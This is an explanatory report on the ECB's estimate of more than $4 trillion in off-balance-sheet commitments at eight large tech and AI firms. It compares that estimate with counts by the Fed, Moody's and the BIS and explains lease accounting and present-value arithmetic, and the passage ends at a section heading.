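# The European Central Bank's estimate of more than $4 trillion in big tech commitments kept off the balance sheet

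## What the ECB said and the accounting terms needed to read it

On 18 November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), the central bank of the countries that use the euro, published an estimate that eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, had more than $4 trillion in "total off-balance-sheet commitments" as of the second quarter of 2026. These are payments the companies have promised to make under contracts that do not appear as liabilities on their balance sheets. The ECB said the sum was "well in excess of their outstanding on-balance-sheet liabilities", as reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) in the magazine *Fortune*.

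The estimate appears in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), in Box 3, which starts on page 49 in a section on artificial intelligence (AI) firms' need for outside finance. A box in a central bank report is a short study within a longer chapter, usually with its own authors. Maria Leonor Puga and five ECB colleagues wrote this one, *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (2026). The figure of more than $4 trillion is rounded, has no stated upper limit, and excludes contracts the companies have signed since the second quarter.

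The ECB publishes the Review twice a year to make policymakers, the financial industry and the public aware of systemic risks, which threaten the financial system as a whole rather than a single bank or fund. It covers American technology firms because Europeans increasingly lend to them. Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026), in *Big tech, big debt*, a post on the ECB's blog of 31 August, counted about €40 billion of outstanding euro bonds from five American hyperscalers. These companies run very large data centres and rent out the computing or use it for their own services. Their bonds make up only a little over 1% of the benchmark indices for euro corporate bonds, but hyperscalers accounted for 15% of the rise in euro area holdings of such bonds in the year to March 2026, with strong demand from pension funds and insurers. According to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations,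 sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026), euro area investors' direct exposure to an abrupt fall in AI valuations comes from these euro bonds. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, writes in the Review's foreword that even if banks have no material direct exposure to a correction, losses could still reach them through their strong links with non-banks, such as investment funds and insurers.

### Liabilities, debt and commitments

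A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes (its liabilities) on a single day. Accountants count an obligation as a liability only if the company already has it on that day because of a past event. For example, a supplier has delivered goods but hasn't been paid, or a customer has paid in advance for a service the company hasn't yet provided. Debt is the part of liabilities that comes from borrowing, mainly through bonds and bank loans, and it normally carries interest and a repayment date.

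If the ECB means "liabilities" in the accounting sense, it is saying that the commitments exceed everything the companies have recorded as owing, including unpaid bills and taxes. That is a stronger claim than saying the commitments exceed the companies' debt, which covers only what they have borrowed.

An off-balance-sheet commitment is a contractual promise to pay that a company has not recorded as a liability. The payment may be certain, or it may depend on an event. For example, a company that guarantees another company's rent pays only if the tenant fails to.

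Suppose a firm has issued $50 of bonds and then signs a contract to buy $100 of computing over ten years, at $10 a year. The day after signing, its balance sheet still shows $50 of debt. A year later, the supplier has delivered the first $10 of computing, the firm has paid for it and recorded it as a running cost, and $90 of the commitment remains. If the firm had not yet paid that bill on the balance sheet date, the $10 would appear among its liabilities, though not as debt. The last row of the table shows the alternative, in which the firm borrows the $100 and builds its own machines.

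| Situation | Debt on the balance sheet | Commitment outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before signing | $50 | $0 |
| The day after signing | $50 | $100 |
| After one year, first $10 delivered and paid | $50 | $90 |
| No contract: the firm borrows $100 and builds | $150 | $0 |

The firm has promised to pay in both cases, but accountants treat the bonds and the contract differently because the bondholders have already done their part. They handed over $50, and the firm now has to pay it back. Under the computing contract, neither side has done its part yet. The firm will normally owe the money only as the supplier delivers, and its duty to pay is matched by a right to receive computing that was presumably worth about $100 when the two sides agreed the price. Accountants call such a contract executory, and as a rule they record neither the right nor the duty. Recording both would add $100 to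 each side of the balance sheet and leave the firm no richer or poorer.

The rule has exceptions. Under US standards, if a company has placed a firm order for inventory and the market price then falls below the agreed price, it must record the expected loss immediately. Leases follow a separate US rule. Lichtenberg notes that a company records a lease on its balance sheet when the asset goes into use, even though most of the rent may be due years later.

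Companies still disclose large off-balance-sheet commitments in the notes to the accounts, which explain the figures in the main statements and add others the statements leave out. Auditors check the notes as well as the main statements. A typical note gives a total, often with the amounts due in each coming year, and the ECB drew on the companies' own filings for its study. But readers have to look for these commitments, because the usual measures of indebtedness leave them out. If the firm in the example has $200 of assets, its debt is 25% of its assets both before and after it signs the computing contract. If it borrows $100 and builds instead, the ratio rises to 50%.

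The ECB says that when a hyperscaler contracts to use data centres and chips that someone else owns, the promised payments are "debt-like in economic terms", although US standards keep them off the balance sheet. It does not accuse anyone of breaking the rules. The owners of those assets borrow against the promised payments from banks, bond investors or private credit funds (which lend to companies directly, outside the banking system and the public bond market). In the example, the supplier might use its ten-year contract to borrow $70 to build the machines. That debt would sit on the supplier's balance sheet, but the firm's payments would service it. This is a good reason to consider the economic substance of such contracts as well as their accounting treatment. It does not by itself make every dollar of the $4 trillion debt-like, since the ECB applied the phrase specifically to these contracts.

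### From cash flow to borrowing

For most of their history, the large technology companies had little need for such arrangements, or for lenders at all. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, compared Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle with other American firms. The five had long carried substantially less debt relative to their assets and paid for their investments out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in after its running costs.

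The investments then outgrew the cash. Free cash flow is the operating cash flow left after capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers). Aldasoro and colleagues found it dwindling at some of the companies. They considered issuing new shares an unattractive way to fill the gap because AI share prices were volatile, companies had only short periods in which to sell stock, and new shares would dilute existing owners. Debt lets a company spread the cost of a data centre over the years the centre earns money.

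The spending has since risen steeply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies' full-year guidance totals $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. This is more cash than even these businesses generate. According to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026), Amazon had $42.4 billion of operating cash flow in the third quarter and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, a shortfall of about $35 billion. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion.

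A company can cover a gap like that from savings for a while. Increasingly these companies have borrowed, and the published figures for how much vary with who is in the count:

- Hyperscalers alone sold a little over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a box in its March quarterly review.
- With data-centre developers added, the total for 2026 had reached nearly $368 billion by late October, more than six times the amount a year earlier. The figure is Bloomberg's, which 董, in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, relayed in Chinese. On the same data Amazon is this year's fourth-largest bond issuer in the world, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy and ahead of France.
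- The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) casts the net widest. It found that debt issuance tied to advanced computing, from any kind of company, had passed $680 billion by October 2026, against $130 billion in all of 2023, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

According to the Fed's data, advanced computing accounted for less than 6% of the investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe) that nonfinancial companies issued in 2023, and about 31% of those issued this year. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects the recorded debt of the seven largest AI firms to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

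According to a Chinese-language account, *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), the Fed reported that strong cash flows had limited the hyperscalers' need to issue debt, at least until this year. That probably explains some of the difference between the BIS economists' assessment in January and the ECB's in November. The BIS economists, Aldasoro and colleagues, considered the risks to financial stability moderate. They estimated that American investment in data centres and chip factories was about 1% of GDP in mid-2025, and that the boom was half the size of the rise in technology investment during the dot-com years. By November the ECB was comparing the rapid move into debt with the dot-com and subprime bubbles, and the Fed thought the pace of investment might soon overtake that of the 1990s telecoms boom.

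Bonds are the visible part of the change. A hyperscaler can also have another entity raise the money and build the data centre, and sign a long contract to use it. According to the BIS box, this replaces a large upfront outlay with running costs spread over many years and keeps most of the associated debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The box calls the result "shadow borrowing". Aldasoro and colleagues warn that some of these structures might mask leverage rather than remove it. If they are right, even the large bond figures understate how much the companies now depend on other people's money, and estimating their commitments is a way to try to measure the rest.

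The ECB's estimate is of "total off-balance-sheet commitments". *Fortune* summarised it as more than $4 trillion "in AI commitments", and its headline on the Fed's count a day earlier also used the phrase "AI commitments". AI is behind most of this borrowing, but the ECB's total seems to cover everything the companies have signed for, which in Amazon's case could include warehouses as well as chips. The amount for AI could therefore be smaller than the headline number.

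## How the ECB built the estimate and how it compares with other counts

According to Lichtenberg, the ECB worked from the companies' own filings. This suggests that it chose the companies, found the commitments kept off the balance sheet in each one's report for the second quarter of 2026, and added them up. The companies, the type of document and the date are known, but the choices made within each step are less clear. Press accounts of Box 3 give the total without a breakdown, so most of what can be said about those choices is inferred from how American companies report.

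### The eight companies

Five of the eight companies are hyperscalers: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia and Broadcom design chips, and Anthropic develops the Claude AI models and rents computing power from several of the others.

The chip designers belong in such a count because they also make large commitments, such as ordering from manufacturers well in advance. According to 樊's summary of the Fed's report, makers of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models) also often guarantee the resale value of chips that an AI company has pledged as security for a loan.

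The ECB seems to have picked the eight for their links to one another as well as their size. It calls AI financing opaque partly because the firms involved own stakes in one another and have promised to buy from each other. According to a footnote in the box, which Lichtenberg describes, "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon comes from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic. The footnote also lists Nvidia's stakes in Anthropic, in OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing on Nvidia's chips.

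The sample behind the $4 trillion estimate excludes OpenAI and CoreWeave, two of the industry's heaviest users of computing, although both depend on long contracts for computing or data centres.

### What the filings contain

Seven of the eight have been listed on American stock exchanges for years and file quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The SEC used to require a standard table of contractual obligations in annual reports, but dropped the requirement in rules adopted in November 2020. Some companies now give a table of their commitments by year, while others state a total in a sentence or spread the amounts over separate notes on leases, purchases and guarantees.

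Amazon's quarterly reports include a table of contractual commitments that range from bond repayments to leases that have not started. The bonds and the leases already in use are on the balance sheet, so using the table's total would count recorded debt as an off-balance-sheet commitment. Amazon also leaves out routine orders that it can generally cancel. Another company may exclude different orders, and an outsider can't correct for the difference without seeing the contracts.

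The ECB's phrase "total off-balance-sheet commitments" suggests that it counted all the commitments it could find: leases not yet commenced (signed leases on assets the owner has not yet made available), purchase commitments, and guarantees. It probably used undiscounted amounts, which count future payments in full however late they fall due, because companies normally disclose purchase commitments and leases not yet commenced that way. If the ECB simply added the companies' figures together, the total would also include any contracts between two of the eight companies.

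### One date for eight calendars

The "second quarter of 2026" covers different months for some of these companies, and their own quarter numbers don't show which months are included. Microsoft calls the three months to 30 June its fourth quarter, and Nvidia's second quarter ended in late July.

| Company | Last quarter-end on or before 30 June 2026 | Next quarter-end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | 30 June | 30 September |
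| Oracle | 31 May | 31 August |
| Broadcom | 3 May | 2 August |
| Nvidia | 26 April | 26 July |

An analyst can reasonably use either the latest accounts that each company had closed by 30 June or those for the quarter-end nearest that date. The first method uses April figures for Nvidia and May figures for Broadcom and Oracle. The second keeps Oracle's date but moves Nvidia's to 26 July and Broadcom's to 2 August. Either way, the total combines balances from different dates.

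Oracle's financial year ends on 31 May and Microsoft's on 30 June, so their second-quarter figures come from annual reports, which are fully audited and usually have more detailed notes. For the other five listed companies, the ECB would have needed quarterly reports, which are shorter and unaudited, perhaps supplemented with amounts from the previous annual report.

### Where Anthropic's figures could come from

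Anthropic's inclusion is the most puzzling part of the method because the company has no comparable run of quarterly reports. If it had published a prospectus for a share sale, that would be the best source, because it would contain audited accounts with the same kind of notes. Lenders and bond investors also receive accounts, but a central bank could not easily cite those publicly.

Commitments can also be counted from public announcements. In November 2025, for instance, Microsoft announced that Anthropic had committed to buy $30 billion of computing from its Azure cloud service. But announced figures are often rounded, and those given as "up to" an amount may include options as well as firm orders.

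The ECB could also have used the sellers' disclosures. Cloud companies report how much revenue they expect from contracts already signed, including Anthropic's. But they normally give one figure for all customers, which at best sets an upper limit on Anthropic's commitments. Whichever source the ECB used, the Anthropic part of the total is probably less reliable than the rest.

### The Federal Reserve's count

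The Fed published a similar count on 13 November 2026, five days before the ECB. It appeared in a new section of the *Financial Stability Report*, "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". Lichtenberg notes that none of the five previous editions, going back to 2024, had a similar section. The closest was a piece on AI and algorithmic trading a year earlier.

The Fed covered seven of the ECB's eight companies, leaving out Anthropic. It found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees combined. A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay a minimum whether or not it uses what it ordered. A residual value guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount at a set date. The Fed's chart starts in 2020 and, like the ECB's estimate, ends in the second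 quarter of 2026.

Unfortunately, the second amount combines contracts and guarantees. A take-or-pay contract commits the buyer to a payment, while a residual value guarantee costs nothing if the chips or buildings hold their value. The $2 trillion could therefore consist almost entirely of payments the companies are certain to owe, or it could include a large share that may never fall due.

Fed governor Michael Barr presented the result in Milan on 16 November. His speech, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026), described the sum of more than $3 trillion as the "potential maximum nominal value" of the obligations. "Nominal" means that the Fed has not discounted the payments. "Potential maximum" presumably means that it counts each guarantee at the most the company could have to pay. The Fed warns that the amounts are "not directly comparable"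 with debt.

According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), Barr also said in the speech that the obligations had grown faster than the companies' recorded debt and included energy contracts, long data-centre leases and guarantees of resale value. He put the investments of large cloud companies and GPU producers in AI developers and cloud start-ups at more than $100 billion. The recipients use that money to buy or rent chips and computing from the investors. These stakes are small relative to the investors' balance sheets but essential to the recipients. Barr said the recipients would eventually need to replace their suppliers' money with revenue from customers.

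Barr, the official who did most to publicise the $3 trillion figure, nevertheless did not treat it as $3 trillion of debt. He was fairly relaxed about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital. He worried more that investors would struggle to tell who bears the losses, and that indebted hedge funds might have to sell quickly after a sharp fall.

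Accounts of the Fed's figures differ on when the seven companies' recorded debt passes $800 billion. Barr forecast this for the end of the year, but EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), published twelve days after his speech, puts the debt above that level already in the second quarter. Barr's version deserves more weight because he was describing his own institution's work, although the two may define debt differently. In both versions the commitments are roughly four times the debt, but the commitments figure is an undiscounted maximum.

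### Moody's and the Bank for International Settlements

In September, the credit rating agency Moody's counted about $2.8 trillion of AI-related leases, purchase commitments and guarantees off the balance sheets of the five hyperscalers, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). That is eight times the 2023 total of $350 billion. If the later figure is for the middle of 2026, the total has doubled about every ten to twelve months.

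Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites, at second hand, an earlier Moody's count of $662 billion off the balance sheets of the five largest American hyperscalers at the end of 2025, or 113% of their on-balance-sheet debt. That count probably covers only leases not yet commenced, which would fit well with the Fed's count of more than $1 trillion of such leases, at seven companies, by the middle of 2026. Quoting the two Moody's figures as a single series would imply that the total more than quadrupled in about half a year, which probably exaggerates the growth.

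The BIS box of March 2026 gives no total for the arrangements it describes, in which the hyperscaler typically has a minority stake in the entity that owns the data centre and may add guarantees. The "shadow borrowing" in the box is closer to that entity's debt than to the hyperscaler's promised payments, and the two can differ a lot. In the earlier example of a supplier that borrows $70 against a $100 computing contract, the Fed's method would count $100, while a count of the supplier's borrowing would give $70. A BIS total would therefore need adjusting before it could be compared with the ECB's.

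CEO Magazyn Polska's *Bank Anglii ostrzega przed finansowaniem boomu na AI* (2026), a Polish report of 26 November on a warning from the Bank of England, puts the "potential" commitments of the largest technology companies above $4 trillion. This figure may be the Bank's own work, but it matches the ECB's estimate and appeared eight days later, so it would be rash to treat it as independent confirmation. Reports in July 2026 gave a total of $1.65 trillion. The original source of that figure is unclear, and it is of little use for comparison without a list of the companies and contracts behind it.

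| Count | Date of the figures | Companies | Items | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moody's, earlier count | End of 2025 | Five hyperscalers | Probably leases not yet commenced | $662 billion |
| BIS box | March 2026 (publication) | Hyperscalers, with five named as examples | Borrowing by separate entities, serviced by hyperscalers' rent | None given |
| Moody's, later count | September 2026 (publication) | Five hyperscalers | AI-related leases, purchase commitments and guarantees | About $2.8 trillion |
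| Federal Reserve | Second quarter of 2026 | The five, plus Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases not yet commenced, take-or-pay contracts, residual value guarantees | More than $3 trillion |
| ECB | Second quarter of 2026 | The seven, plus Anthropic | "Total off-balance-sheet commitments" | More than $4 trillion |

### Why the ECB's total is higher than the Fed's

Lichtenberg says only that the two central banks covered different companies and used different methods. Readers can roughly test the possible reasons against the published figures.

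The Fed's sum is given as "more than $3 trillion" and the ECB's as "more than $4 trillion", so rounding leaves the size of the gap between them uncertain. The gap would be $200 billion if the sums were $3.9 trillion and $4.1 trillion, but $1.8 trillion if they were $3.1 trillion and $4.9 trillion. The usual figure of about $1 trillion is the middle of that range.

The ECB must have counted contracts that the Fed did not, because differences in valuation can't explain its higher estimate. The Fed does not discount the payments and, on the natural reading of Barr's phrase, counts the guarantees at their maximum, so valuing the same contracts any other way would produce a smaller number.

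Some of those could be contracts signed a little later, but the effect is probably small. Both counts stop at the second quarter, so the four companies whose quarters end on 30 June would have the same date in each. Among the others, only Nvidia and Broadcom would have different dates if one central bank used the latest closed accounts and the other used the nearest quarter-end. Commitments grow by about a fifth in three months at the pace in Moody's figures, so even if Nvidia and Broadcom had $500 billion of commitments between them, the later date would add only about $100 billion.

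The ECB's figure may also be larger because it covers more kinds of commitments. The Fed describes specific items, while the ECB uses the word "total". The ECB's sum could include firm orders that are not take-or-pay, construction contracts, or promises to invest in other companies, and the Fed's could leave out any of these. Electricity doesn't explain the difference, since Barr named energy contracts among the Fed's items.

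Moody's figure gives some reason to doubt that most of the gap comes from counting different categories of commitments. Moody's counted purchase commitments in general and reached $2.8 trillion for five of the Fed's seven companies. If purchase commitments in general were far larger than take-or-pay contracts, Moody's total should have been higher than the Fed's, even with fewer companies. The evidence is weak, however, because Moody's counted only obligations related to AI, and the ECB may have included others.

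The remaining possible explanation is Anthropic. To account for $1 trillion by itself, it would need commitments more than twice the average of the other seven companies, which is roughly $430 billion. That seems high for a much younger company, but it is possible because Anthropic rents computing that a hyperscaler would build for itself, so a larger share of its spending takes the form of contracts with other companies. Most likely, Anthropic's contracts and the ECB's wider categories each explain several hundred billion dollars of the difference. If Anthropic's share is large, much of the difference between the two central banks' estimates comes from the company whose figures are hardest to check, and many of its payments would go to other companies in the sample.

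## Leases signed for data centres that are not yet in use

Leases not yet commenced are the easiest part of the total for outsiders to check, because the hyperscalers regularly publish a figure for them. They account for more than $1 trillion of the Fed's $3 trillion. Typically, a company signs a lease on an unfinished building and starts paying rent a year or more later.

### One lease, from signature to balance sheet

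On 1 December 2026 Hut 8, an American data-centre developer, announced an 18-year lease worth $7.2 billion with an AI company it did not name. According to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out*, the project will use about 200 megawatts of grid capacity that is already live, and Hut 8 aims to complete it in the second quarter of 2027. Hut 8 expects the lease to bring in an average of $400 million a year after operating costs. The rent also averages $400 million a year ($7.2 billion divided by 18), so the tenant presumably pays for electricity and upkeep on top of the rent.

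A signed lease helps a developer borrow long before any rent arrives. Lenders are wary of a data centre with no tenant, but they will lend against 18 years of rent from a company they trust to pay. If a lender charges 7% and wants the rent to be 1.3 times the yearly loan payment, rent of $400 million a year supports loan payments of about $308 million, enough to repay a loan of about $3.1 billion over 18 years. Hut 8's own terms may be quite different.

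Large projects often borrow through a separate entity of the kind BIS describes, and a group of sponsors also puts some of its own money into that entity. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and various private lending funds hold the riskier slices of developers' debt.

The tenant records no lease on its balance sheet while the developer is building. When the developer hands over the building, the tenant records a liability for the present value of the rent (what the future payments are worth on that day) and an asset of about the same size for its right to use the building. The table applies this to the Hut 8 lease, assuming a 6% interest rate for the tenant, equal rent payments at the end of each year, and the $3.1 billion loan from the example.

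| Date | Rent still to pay | Liability on the tenant's balance sheet | Developer's loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature, December 2026 | $7.2 billion | None | None yet |
| Just before handover, 2027 | $7.2 billion | None | $3.1 billion |
| Handover | $7.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $3.1 billion |
| One year later | $6.8 billion | $4.2 billion | $3.0 billion |

Just before handover, lenders have $3.1 billion at stake based on the tenant's promise, which does not appear on its balance sheet. But the tenant doesn't owe the rent yet, and if the developer runs out of money or never finishes the building, the loss falls mainly on the developer and its lenders. This is a good argument for recording nothing when the lease is signed, but a weaker one a month before handover, when the building is nearly complete and the tenant is almost certain to owe the money.

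### The rule on when a lease starts

Under the US lease standard, ASC 842, a lease commences on the day the owner makes the asset available for the tenant to use. The tenant measures and records the lease on that day, rather than when it signs the contract or switches on its servers. If a landlord hands over a finished hall and the tenant spends six months installing equipment, the lease goes on the balance sheet at the handover, even if the landlord charges no rent until the six months are over. On a large campus the owner may hand over one hall at a time, so a single contract can move onto the balance sheet in stages.

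An exception applies to tenants that control a building during construction, for example because they could take over the unfinished structure at any time. Such a tenant has to treat the construction as its own and record the costs as they arise. A company that wants to keep a project off its balance sheet until handover therefore has to leave control with the developer.

ASC 842 also requires tenants to disclose information about leases that have not commenced but create significant rights and obligations. It does not prescribe a table, or a breakdown by year. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, an explainer in the newsletter Second Order, shows how much the results vary:

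- Microsoft and Alphabet put the figure beneath their tables of future lease payments.
- Meta puts it in a separate note on commitments.
- Oracle calls the same item "additional lease commitments".
- Amazon includes it as one line of its commitments table, split by year, so readers can see when the money falls due.

The ECB notes that such commitments stay off the balance sheet "under US accounting standards". Leases that have not commenced also stay off it under IFRS 16, the international standard that listed European groups use, which defines the commencement date in the same way. A European company with Microsoft's contracts would therefore keep them off its balance sheet for just as long. IFRS 16 also requires tenants to disclose their exposure to leases they have signed but that have not commenced.

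IFRS 16 and US standards treat leases differently after handover. Under IFRS 16, a tenant accounts for nearly every lease as if it had borrowed to buy the right to use the asset, so it reports depreciation and interest. US standards use that treatment only for finance leases, which resemble a purchase. For other leases, called operating leases, the tenant normally reports a single rental cost, spread evenly over the lease. Both types go on the balance sheet, but companies and analysts often exclude operating leases when they calculate debt.

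According to the newsletter techstock01, in *Microsoft*, the company now assumes that its data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15. This can change how a lease is classified, because one test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and companies commonly set the bar at 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so it can become an operating lease. Microsoft includes finance leases in its reported capital spending but not operating leases, so its expected spending for calendar 2026 fell from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, with no change in what it planned to build. The leases will still reach the balance sheet at handover, and the new assumption doesn't change the total for leases not yet commenced, but reported capital spending now includes less of Microsoft's investment.

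### How much the companies have signed

Sean adds up the leases that have not yet started in the five hyperscalers' latest filings and gets about $1.3 trillion. An earlier count in iTnews' *AI data centre race builds US$1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* came to $1.09 trillion. That count probably uses the mid-year filings, since it fits the Fed's figure for the second quarter. If so, the total rose by about a fifth in one quarter.

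| Company | Earlier amount | Later amount | Lease terms | Start dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $92.7 billion (June 2025) | $329.1 billion (June 2026) | 1 to 20 years | July 2026 to June 2033 |
| Meta | $58.1 billion (September 2025) | $355.7 billion (September 2026) | More than 1 year to 30 years | Late 2026 to 2036 |
| Alphabet | $23.9 billion (June 2025) | $42.6 billion (September 2025) | 1 to 25 years | 2025 to 2031 |

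Microsoft's total grew to $329.1 billion, about three and a half times its level a year earlier. This figure comes from its annual report, and BTW Media points out that some of the leases included still depend on contractual conditions, so the company might never owe the full amount. A good part of the growth is very recent. The Irish Times published *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) on 30 July, a month after the financial year ended.

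Meta's commitments under such leases have grown faster, to about six times their level a year before. The 2025 figure comes from the data site OpenCapital, and the September 2026 figure comes from InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Bloomberg. InternetUA gives 2036 as the year the leases end. Meta's own first-quarter note, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), gives it as the last year in which one of them starts, so a 30-year lease starting then would run until 2066.

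Meta's leases also show how quickly the ECB's estimate has become outdated. According to BTW Media, Meta's leases not yet commenced rose from $182.9 billion at the end of March to $279.0 billion at the end of June. In July it signed about $68 billion more, on terms of 18 to 20 years, for data centres that should open in 2027 and 2028. Those contracts were signed a few weeks after the ECB's second-quarter cut-off and equal nearly 90% of Meta's net increase in the third quarter.

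Alphabet's total started from a lower base. It nearly doubled over three months in 2025, according to the two disclosures in the table, which Fortune (2026) quotes. Sean puts its growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 53%, twice Meta's rate.

Bloomberg counted $261 billion of these leases for Oracle from company filings in March 2026, according to Particle News. This was the largest amount in the industry at the time, ahead of Microsoft's $155 billion and Meta's $104 billion. Oracle's total surged in 2025, at about the time of a large cloud contract with OpenAI, and iTnews considers its apparent concentration risk the largest of any company. Oracle's leases also start sooner than the others', between September 2026 and May 2029 according to Sean (from the second quarter of its 2027 financial year to the end of its 2029 financial year). Oracle will therefore have to put nearly all of them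 on its balance sheet within three years, while Meta can spread its own over ten.

Amazon's share is harder to work out. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' combined lease commitments at more than $700 billion in March. Microsoft, Meta and Oracle accounted for $520 billion, which leaves at least $180 billion for Amazon and the rest of the group.

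Each of these figures is a balance that rises when a company signs new leases and falls when landlords hand over buildings. If Microsoft's figure falls one quarter, the most likely reason will be that some buildings have opened and their leases have moved onto the balance sheet. The total a company owes its landlords includes both the leases that have not started and those already on its balance sheet. Moody's Ratings (2026) added the two in February and found $969 billion of undiscounted lease payments at the five hyperscalers, most of them for leases that had not started. This supports reading Moody's earlier count of $662 billion as covering only leases that had not started, which would leave $307 billion for leases already in use.

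Anthropic is about as large a tenant as Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports, from the company's filing for a share sale, that Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by 30 June 2026. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. The article appeared on 3 November, two weeks before the ECB's Review, so the ECB may have had the filing to work from instead of press announcements, though it could have finished collecting its data earlier.

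If the ECB did count these leases, they account for about a third of the usual $1 trillion gap between its estimate and the Fed's. Adding them to the $1.09 trillion at the five hyperscalers would bring the total for leases that have not yet started to about $1.4 trillion, roughly a third of the ECB's estimate.

### What $100 billion of future rent is worth

The liability that a tenant records at handover is smaller than the undiscounted rent it disclosed beforehand. For level rent at the end of each year, its size is

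present value = yearly rent × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

where r is the interest rate and n the number of years. Take $100 billion of rent spread evenly over 15 years, or $6.67 billion a year. At 6% the fraction comes to 9.71, and 9.71 times $6.67 billion is about $65 billion. That is the liability on the day the lease starts.

Two years before the lease starts, every payment is two years further away, so discounting at 6% a year for those two years lowers the present value to about $58 billion. No company publishes this figure, because the lease is not on the balance sheet yet, but it is the fairest one to compare with debt that exists today.

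| $100 billion of rent spread over | Value at the start, at 6% | Value two years earlier, at 6% | Value at the start, at 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | $84 billion | $75 billion | $80 billion |
| 15 years | $65 billion | $58 billion | $57 billion |
| 20 years | $57 billion | $51 billion | $49 billion |

The length of the lease matters more here than the interest rate. Meta's July leases, at $68 billion over about 19 years, would be worth roughly $40 billion at the start. Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so the chip leases last about five years. A dollar of rent on them is worth 84 cents at the start, and it falls due much sooner than Meta's. Two companies with the same undiscounted total can therefore face quite different burdens.

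US standards require a tenant to calculate its lease liability using the interest rate built into the lease, if it can readily determine that rate. Otherwise, it uses the rate it would pay to borrow a similar amount against security over a similar period. Somewhat perversely, a company with a weaker credit rating uses a higher rate and so records a smaller liability for the same rent.

In June 2025, Microsoft had $60.5 billion of payments left on finance leases that had already started. Its accounts recorded them at $46.2 billion, or 76% of the total, because future payments are discounted to their present value. The proportion was 90% for operating leases, most of which had fewer years left. It should be below 76% for leases that have not started, because most of their payments are further off.

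If the hyperscalers' $1.3 trillion consisted entirely of 15-year leases starting in two years, it would be worth about $750 billion today, discounted at 6% a year. The actual terms and start dates could raise or lower that value by $100 billion or more. Even so, treating the published figure as equivalent to today's debt probably overstates the obligation by a wide margin.

### Short terms and renewal options

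Renewal options can instead make the published figure too low. A tenant counts the period during which it can't cancel, and adds a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which is a high bar under both US and international standards. Suppose the tenant in the example signs for five years, with options to renew twice for five more years each. It may well stay for 15 years and pay the full $100 billion. But unless it is reasonably certain to renew, it discloses only $33 billion before the lease starts and records about $28 billion at handover.

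Companies have to judge whether they will renew a lease from their economic incentives, such as the cost of moving and how the renewal rent compares with the market. For a data centre, these incentives can point either way. A tenant that has installed expensive cooling in a region where new grid connections take years has strong reasons to stay. But the chips inside may need replacing after five or six years, and the tenant can plausibly say that it will decide then whether it still wants the building. After the lease has started, a major event within the tenant's control, such as a costly refit, can require it to reassess. If it now expects to renew, its liability rises sharply even though it has signed no new contract.

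A lender that expects to wait 15 years to be repaid will be nervous about a five-year lease. In exchange for the shorter term, developers and their lenders may ask for higher rent or for a guarantee about the building's value if the tenant leaves. The best-known example is Meta's lease on its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which has an initial term of four years.

It is hard to tell how common short terms are. Microsoft's "1 to 20 years" would be accurate whether nearly all of its leases ran for 20 years or nearly all ran for three. The recent large deals with published terms are long, at 18 years for Hut 8's tenant and 18 to 20 for Meta's July leases. Renewal options make little difference to the amounts in contracts like those, because the tenant has already committed to most of the building's useful life.

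The figures also generally exclude payments that vary with use, such as metered electricity, because these don't count as lease payments. They may also exclude services in the contract, such as maintenance, which the tenant may account for separately. As with Hut 8's tenant, rent is only part of the cost of occupying the building.

### What a tenant can do if it no longer wants the building

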